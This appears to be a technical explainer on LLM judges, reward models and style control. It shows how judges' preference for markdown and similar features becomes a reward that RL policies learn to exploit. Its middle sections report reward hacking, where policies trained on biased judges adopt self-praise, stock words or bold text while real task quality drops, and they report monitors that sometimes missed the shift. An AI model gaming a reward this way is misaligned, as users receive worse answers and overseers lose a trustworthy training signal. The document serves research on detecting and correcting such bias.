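# Style-Controlled LLM Judge Scores as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

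## Judges, rewards and the difference between ranking and training

Chatbot developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grading model, or LLM judge, tends to give higher marks to answers with headers, bullet lists, bold text or a certain tone, even when the content is no better. Style control is a statistical correction for this tendency. A regression estimates how much each listed feature affects the verdicts, and the analyst removes that effect from the score. The method comes from leaderboards that rank finished models, such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer.

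The corrected score could also serve as a reward, the number that a language model is trained to increase, but it is much less clear whether it would work well for this. A model that gets no reward for bullet lists might learn to write better answers, or it might learn some other surface habit that raises the judge's score and that the regression did not control for.

### Judges and reward models

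An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described two basic forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

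LLM judges are attractive because they are cheaper than human raters. GPT-4, the strongest judge in that 2023 work, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But that rate is an average over many answers, so a judge can agree with people often and still be consistently biased when it disagrees. The same experiments showed several biases, including one towards whichever answer came first and another towards longer answers.

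A reward model does a similar job by other means. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and fit the whole to pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The fit needs some rule that turns numbers into choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ have scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that $y_1$ wins is

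$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores have even odds of winning, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser, so the loss is large when the model scores the loser above the winner. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

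A reward model learns its preferences from labelled comparisons and returns only a number, whereas a prompted judge follows written instructions and can give reasons. The two categories now overlap. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts graders into three families: off-the-shelf models with a judging prompt, scalar reward models, and generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a preference. *J1* (2025) draws the distinction by whether the score comes from a separate output layer or from tokens the language model writes. Terminology also varies. *RewardBench* (2024) prefers "generative reward modeling" when the judgements are used in training, while *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both reward models and judges. The distinction matters less for style control than it might seem, because a correction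 applied to the finished score can work with either kind of grader.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy and is written $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. In each round of training, the policy samples some answers, the judge scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

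A judge's output can be turned into a reward in several ways. Liu and colleagues had their single-answer judges score from 0 to 9 and used the expected score, $s=\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to digit $x$. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives a reward of 7.5. This signal is finer, but a stylistic bias too slight to change the judge's digit can still affect the reward. With pairwise judges, they set an answer's reward to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training then took roughly six times as long because, as noted above, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

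A third option is a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the standard way of adding up:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[\text{criterion } k \text{ met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}.$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 4/6. Such a checklist apparently still leaves room for the judge's own preferences, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same.

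Four optimisation methods come up repeatedly in this literature.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy in small steps. Its objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which removes the incentive for a very large change in one update.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping but, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, drops the critic, a second network typically as large as the policy. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes the baseline from the group's own scores. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
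- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It trains directly on labelled pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. A judge enters by labelling the pairs.
- **Best-of-N selection** involves no training. The policy writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the survivor outscores a fresh single sample with probability N/(N+1), so eight samples already give 89%.

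### What the policy converges to

Most of the theory assumes a reward with a leash attached. The training objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. In practice, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate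 Overoptimization* (2023) describes for PPO, the program subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$ from the reward of each answer, with the initial model as the reference.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, one can substitute $\pi^*$ into the definition of KL divergence and rearrange, which shows that the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from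 a single KL identity*, derives the result in a similar way and traces it back through control theory and statistical physics, where the same expression is the Boltzmann distribution. He notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

It is easier to see what the formula does if one compares two answers, since $Z(x)$ then drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

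As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt has no effect, but the size of the gaps between rewards matters a great deal. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

The formula is an idealisation, since real training stops after a limited number of steps and may never reach the optimum. Some practitioners also drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set $\beta=0$ by default because the penalty did not improve their results. The objective then no longer keeps the policy near its starting point, and the theoretical optimum puts all probability on whatever scores highest. Some of their policies did end up producing outputs that scored very well but were useless to the person asking. Best-of-N has no explicit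 penalty either, but N limits how far it can move from the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is usually estimated as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.2 for eight samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this estimate is not exact and constructs a case where the gap between it and the true value grows without limit.

### The same advice in two layouts

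In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses a question about sleeping better to show how the format of chatbot answers has changed. An early model replies in one plain sentence. Lambert compares this with a richer answer that has headings, numbered steps and bullets. The richer answer also contains more advice, so a judge may pick it for reasons unrelated to its layout.

Comparing two answers that give the same advice isolates the effect of layout. Suppose the first answer is a sentence: "Get up at the same hour every day, have no coffee after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark." The second puts the same three instructions in bullets under the header "How to sleep better", with the opening words of each in bold. Suppose a judge gives the prose 7 and the list 8.

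Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Although the content is identical, some unknown part of the extra point may reflect quality, because a list may be easier to use at bedtime than a sentence. Lambert himself holds that the style in which a model presents information is crucial to how people learn it. A regression on layout features cannot by itself separate quality from bias.

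If the raw score, which favors the list by one point, is used as the reward, and the reference model writes the list one time in five and the prose otherwise, the optimal policy writes the list 65% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 99.98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Best-of-8 selection returns a list if any of the eight samples is one, which happens in 83% of cases. In GRPO, a group with two lists and six prose answers gives each list an advantage of about +1.7 and each prose answer about −0.6. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these advantages would be the same if the judge preferred lists by only a tenth of a point. When answers to a prompt differ in little except layout, a faint preference for lists is enough to shift the policy strongly toward them.

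Suppose next that an analyst corrects for layout, and that the regression puts the value of the list format at 1.2 points when the judge's actual preference is 1.0. On a leaderboard the damage is modest. A chatbot that always writes lists comes out a fifth of a point too low against one that never does. Both chatbots are finished, and their answers stay exactly as they were. (Their developers may study the ranking and build the next version to suit it, but that loop is slow and runs through people's decisions.)

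In training, the same error enters the exponential. Only an exact correction keeps lists at the reference model's 20% share. Here the list has a corrected score of 6.8 against 7 for the prose, so at $\beta=0.1$ its share falls to about 3%. If the regression had erred by the same amount in the other direction, with an estimate of 0.8, the share would have risen to 65%.

Training also raises a problem that ranking does not, because the policy stops writing answers like the fixed collection on which the analyst estimated the correction. A value per bullet point that fits answers with three to six bullets may be badly wrong for answers with none, or for answers that create the same choppy effect with very short paragraphs. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, on which people estimate and check a correction, from the distribution that the optimised policy produces. In the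 standard form of correction they analyse, the score's measured dependence on the targeted feature is zero on the audit distribution by construction. That dependence is generally not zero on the policy's own answers, and the score's dependence on other features can differ there too.

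## How strongly judges favour formatting, and what policies learn from it

The judge in the sleep example scored a list one point higher than prose with the same advice. Real judges show a similar preference when researchers give them matched answers, but its strength varies widely between judges. Without a correction for this preference, training can teach the policy to use formatting habitually.

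### The same answer in markdown and in prose

*Judging the Judges* measured judges' preference for formatting on 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. For every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same answer twice, once in markdown (markup for headers, bullets and bold text) and once in plain prose. Five judges compared the two versions and could declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gives 100 verdicts per judge and cancels any preference for the answer shown first.

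The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks markdown scores +1. The last column below comes from a comparison with human readers on 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Style score, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
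| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | | | | 57% |

Answer order had little effect on these judges. Given two identical answers, none favoured the first by more than 0.04. When answers were padded, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. Llama's score for length (+0.44) is slightly above its score for markdown (+0.40), although the paper describes layout as much the stronger bias in every judge.

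Fifty pairs are enough to establish a score of +0.76, but chance could easily produce a score of +0.10. The scores for single topics rest on ten pairs each. The design also relies on Gemini 2.5 Flash having kept the content the same. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because when the same model was asked to lengthen 50 answers for the verbosity test, it shortened 16 of them. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so anyone who uses a newer judge would have to measure that judge separately.

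Better prompting helped only partly. When the judges had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude's style score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. With a more elaborate procedure, which added a five-part rubric and ran every comparison in both orders, Gemini Pro scored 0.74 and Claude 0.73, slightly above its original 0.68.

### Bias or readability

A judge is right to favour markdown if it serves readers better. In *Judging the Judges*, the author and one volunteer tested this by reading 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed and the order randomised, and picking the answer they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *Judging the Judges* concludes that the preference is bias in every judge except GPT-4o.

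The human preference rate of 57% for markdown comes from sixty verdicts by two people, so it carries a margin of about 13 percentage points. The true rate could be as high as 70%, just below Llama's 73%. But Llama was more one-sided than these percentages suggest. It chose prose in only 3% of the pairs and called the rest ties, whereas the annotators recorded no ties. When Llama did choose, it took markdown about 96% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 57%, equal to the human figure.

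The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, roughly what chance would produce. If markdown had made particular answers clearly easier to read, they should have agreed on those answers more often. Readers' tastes may differ, or two people may be too few to show a pattern. Either way, the strongest judges nearly always gave the same verdict on pairs where people did not agree, so training a policy on those verdicts would give it no information about the disagreement.

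The results by topic are the best evidence that the judges' preference for markdown has some justification. Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown in every mathematics comparison but showed little or no preference in creative writing. Headers and numbered steps are more useful in a derivation than in a story, and the author concedes in an appendix that the judges may be responding to a real advantage on technical questions. The human results are not broken down by topic, so they do not show whether people reading mathematics would also choose markdown nearly every time. They also measure which answer people would rather read, which may not be the one they would understand better.

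Some of the judges' preference for formatting probably reflects what readers want. But Gemini Pro's preference exceeds the human rate by at least 27 points, even at the top of the margin of error, and that excess is hard to explain as readability. A correction that set the value of markdown to zero would remove both the excess and the part that probably reflects what readers want.

### One pattern at a time

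An earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), measured Markdown features such as bold text and lists separately. It first examined existing preference data and found that preferred answers were longer on average. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, they averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others. In about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares models' answers with a reference answer, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

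The preference for formatting was weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately. Its preferred answers even had slightly fewer exclamation marks than the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specific criteria draw attention away from format.

Counts like these cannot separate format from content, because a stronger model may write better answers and also use more bold text. The researchers therefore collected answers that contained a given pattern and removed only that pattern, which produced 200 pairs for each pattern. If ties count as half a win, a judge indifferent to the pattern would give the version containing it a 50% win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rates for that version were 89.5% for bold, 86.75% for emojis and 88.75% for an affirmative tone, such as an opening "Sure". For lists, the paper's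 summary gives 75.75%, but its detailed count of wins, ties and losses works out at 71%.

Counting each tie as half a win hides how rarely GPT-4 Turbo preferred the plain version to the list. It called 53% of those pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in only 2.5%. Converted to the scale of *Judging the Judges*, its preferences are +0.79 for bold, +0.42 for lists, about +0.74 for emojis and about +0.78 for affirmative tone. GPT-4o, from the same company, scored +0.10 for markdown as a whole. The two tests differ in design, but the gap suggests that one cannot guess a judge's preferences from its maker.

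A judge's preference for formatting can also overturn its judgement about content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to the question of how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reached 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second, which set out the mathematics more rigorously. After the researchers bolded parts of the first answer and changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred the first.

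Trained reward models varied even more than prompted judges. FsfairX, an open reward model, picked the version with emojis in 15% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to compare answers, picked it in 97%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was neutral on lists, favoured answers without affirmative openings, and chose bold text 98% of the time. A style coefficient estimated for one grader could therefore have the wrong sign for another.

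### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They first removed the samples containing the pattern under study from a set of about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists in 51% of the edited pairs, which is essentially no preference. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same text without one.

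Adding 0.14% of such pairs, about a hundred at most, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. Adding 0.7%, about five hundred at most, raised it to 77.5%, and doubling that amount raised it by only two more points. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

A small number of added pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in the list, so the model can reduce its Bradley–Terry loss on them only by giving the list itself a higher score. The rest of the data contains no lists, so nothing in it would push that score back down. Ordinary preference data would probably need more examples to have the same effect, because good content and formatting are mixed together and some winning answers are plain. But formatted answers also make up far more than a fraction of a percent of ordinary data.

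Deleting every example of bold text from the training data did not fully remove the preference for it either. The model still preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs, about two standard errors above 50%.

### From a biased reward to a formatted policy

Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train policies. In offline DPO, the starting model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and training uses these fixed pairs. Online DPO has three rounds, and the model writes new answers before each one. PPO also trains on new answers from the current policy. Offline and online DPO used the same number of reward model queries. The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B that used almost no bold text, and the reward model's training data included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs.

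| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% |

Bold text was rare at first, then rose to about a quarter of answers under both online methods but only 4% under offline DPO. The difference was smaller for lists, where PPO ended just two points above offline DPO. The amount of data does not seem to explain the gap, since a single round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000. Later rounds add new answers to score, so once the policy writes more bold text, more of those answers contain it and the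 reward model can reward it again.

Unlike the other version of DPO, the online runs also replaced the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty measured only how far the policy had moved since the last round. The experiment does not show how much of the extra bold text came from fresh samples and how much from replacing the reference model.

Policies can learn to favour formatting even when nobody deliberately adds the bias. Zhang and colleagues compared their policies with two that other researchers had trained from the same starting model, using reward models fitted to ordinary preference data. One, trained with online DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased runs. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in 8% of its answers and lists in 57%.

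The rise in AlpacaEval win rates may partly reflect better answers, but it could also reflect formatting, because the judge, GPT-4, itself favours bold text and lists, and length control removes only the effect of length. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks, where an answer is right or wrong, changed by less than four points in either direction. These benchmarks are an imperfect check, since most of the training prompts were not mathematical.

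Best-of-N selection produced a milder version of the same drift. Before selection, a chat version of Llama-3-8B already put bold text in 42.8% of its answers and lists in 57.1%. As N grew, selection with the doubly biased reward model raised those shares to 51.9% and 64.4%.

### When the judge's verdict is the reward

These policies learned from a trained reward model. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge's rubric score directly as the reward in GRPO. With an ordinary judge it would be hard to tell when a policy had begun to exploit a bias, because true quality is unobservable and the judge's biases are tangled together. So the researchers planted a bias of their own:

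$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer. In the main runs $\alpha$ was 0.5, the same as the clean score above which the researchers counted an answer as successful. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the two parts separately.

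The researchers tested four features: particular words, a tone of blessing or well-wishing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. Each feature had one run on VerInstruct, which contains instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, which contains health questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these patterns too rarely on those tasks to learn that they raised the reward.

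The six shortcuts took hold at very different times. The researchers dated each shortcut's onset to the first step at which its bonus had clearly raised the average reward and its feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. They also computed an odds ratio for each feature from the first 60 steps, before any of the shortcuts had taken hold. This ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

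| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Wang and colleagues infer that a policy finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature often accompanies good answers, because reinforcing those answers also makes their other features more common. This is plausible, but the evidence is six runs, and both of the very low odds ratios are for self-praise, which policies may be slow to learn for some other reason. If the explanation holds, style control would have the most trouble with the habits a policy picks up first, because features that often accompany good answers are the hardest for a regression to separate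 from quality.

Models that learned the shortcuts became worse at the tasks themselves. On a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without the planted bias scored 33.3, while the three biased models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but the model that had learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The harm was much smaller on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without the bias. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same features that the policy had learned to produce.

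The planted bias is simpler than a natural one. It adds a fixed bonus for a single feature, whereas a judge such as Gemini Pro rewards a mixture of features by varying amounts. The clean score excludes only the planted bonus, and the judge that produced it presumably has biases of its own. Still, features with lower odds ratios took longer to emerge whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

### Spotting the shortcut in the training logs

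A normal training run has no clean score to compare with. Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the onset without one, using the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in the log. Their agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures that change with small programs, and narrows down the step at which it began.

Across the six runs, the best version missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total. The layout run accounted for 82 of these steps. The shortcut emerged so gradually in that run that the reference onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which checked a few answers and the policy's written reasoning at 16 fixed steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Adding the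 scores to its input did not help.

The advantage seems to come from comparing answers over time. In one VerInstruct run, the policy had learned to repeat the word "empower". A single answer containing the word looks normal, and the pattern becomes obvious only when compared with answers from a few hundred steps earlier. But all six runs contained a shortcut, so they can test how accurately a detector identifies when a shortcut began, but not how often it would raise a false alarm in a run without one.

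### Why format changes before content

Zhang and colleagues attribute the amplification to format being an easier way for a policy to raise its reward than better content. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section illustrates this, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities. Suppose a model writes a list in 27% of its answers, like the starting model above, and gets a certain hard question right 1% of the time. If the judge gives one point for a list and one point for a correct answer, then with $\beta=0.5$ the optimal share of lists is 73%, but the optimal share of correct answers is only 7%.

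Sampling widens the gap, because a GRPO group of eight answers has a 92% chance of including at least one list and an 8% chance of including at least one correct answer. The policy therefore learns something about lists from most groups, but learns about the hard question from very few.

Formatting also transfers from one prompt to another. A policy that has learned to bold key terms can do so on any question, whereas learning the right dose of one medicine does little to help it answer a question about tax. This may be why bold text could spread from such a low base. At 0.4% of answers, it would appear only about 370 times in five samples for each of 20,000 prompts, but each case pushes the policy in the same direction. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case with a trained reward model in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Nearly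 all the answers from their smallest Qwen policy came to open with "Unfortunately", which they interpreted as a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content.

The judge's consistency probably adds to the effect. Gemini Pro chose markdown in 97% of the matched pairs that people also read, but it agreed with human verdicts on only 66% of ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench. A policy trained on such verdicts would get a steadier signal about layout than about quality.

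Formats are not always easy for a policy to learn, though. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each of their four features, it succeeded every time with the particular words, 99% of the time with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the three-part layout. That layout was also the slowest shortcut to spread once it had appeared. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. Bullets and bold text are not this hard for a small model to produce, and a larger model might well produce the three-part layout easily too.

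## How style control works in model rankings

People who vote on Chatbot Arena also tend to prefer long, formatted answers. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on the site with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although users' experience suggested that Claude deserved a higher rank. That August, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, introduced style control in the post *Does style matter?* to measure how much of a model's rank comes from presentation. The site later took the names LMArena and Arena.

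### One battle in the regression

Each vote decides a battle between two models. For battle $i$, the vector $X_i$ has one entry per model, which is $+1$ for the model on the left, $-1$ for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The outcome $Y_i$ is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. The ordinary ranking gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and predicts a left-hand win with probability $\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)$. Since $X_i^\top\beta$ is the left model's strength minus the right model's, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

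Style control adds a second vector, $Z_i$, with one entry per style feature. The 2024 version had four features: the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold elements and list elements. If $a$ and $b$ are the values of a feature in the left and right answers, its entry is

$$\text{normalize}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right).$$

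The fraction measures relative difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give −0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Oddly, for markdown, one bold phrase against none gives the same value, 1, as twenty against none. If neither answer has any bold text, the fraction is 0/0. LMSYS does not mention this case, but the sensible value is 0.

The regression then estimates both sets of coefficients together:

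$$\hat\beta,\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma),\,Y_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is the negative log of the probability that the formula assigned to the actual result. The model coefficients $\hat\beta$ determine the new ranking. All models share the style coefficients $\hat\gamma$, which measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

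Suppose the left-hand model has a strength of 0.3 and the right-hand model 0.5. Based on strength alone, the left-hand model has a 45.0% chance of winning. The table adds the effect of style for two invented answers, using the coefficients LMSYS estimated in 2024.

| Feature | Left answer | Right answer | Fraction | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.249 | 0.050 |
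| List elements | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Bold elements | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.019 | −0.019 |

The contributions add up to about 0.06, which raises the left-hand model's chance to 46.5%.

This calculation uses the fractions as they stand, which probably understates the effect. LMSYS never defines the outer "normalize", but it notes in the post that style coefficients need proper normalisation before they can be compared, and then compares them. The term most likely means standardisation, which is dividing each feature by its standard deviation across all battles. If that standard deviation were 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features, the contributions would total 0.22 and the left-hand model's chance would be 50.6%, so style would cancel the other model's entire advantage. Converting a published coefficient into odds for a particular pair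 of answers requires knowing the scale. If the features are standardised, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the time.

The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking. A model that beats a rival in 55% of votes leads by 0.20 in log-odds. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, length accounts for about 0.25, so the model's controlled strength is roughly 0.05 below its rival's.

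The regression can separate strength from style only because a model's style varies between battles. It estimates the effect of length largely from how much better a model does when its answer is longer than usual for that matchup. It then uses the same estimate to adjust for average length differences between models, although the effect of length may differ there. For example, if a model writes more on the questions it knows most about, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of knowledge.

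### What changed in the 2024 ranking

Length had by far the largest coefficient, but the markdown coefficients depended heavily on whether length was in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, for bold from 0.019 to 0.056 and for headers from 0.024 to 0.044. Longer answers tend to contain more of all three, so the markdown coefficients then included part of the effect of length. When LMSYS left out markdown instead, the length coefficient rose only from 0.249 to 0.267.

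The choice of features also affected the ranking. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell well behind the larger models. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall after the full correction and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

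Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, eight when it controlled for markdown alone, and six when it controlled for both. Controlling for markdown alone probably raised Opus more than controlling for both because, without length in the regression, the markdown coefficients were too large and overcorrected for Opus's plainer layout.

### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emojis and tone. A program can count emojis, but tone requires judgment, so LMArena used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify it. The model read each conversation with instructions to ignore the user's messages, and labeled the chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

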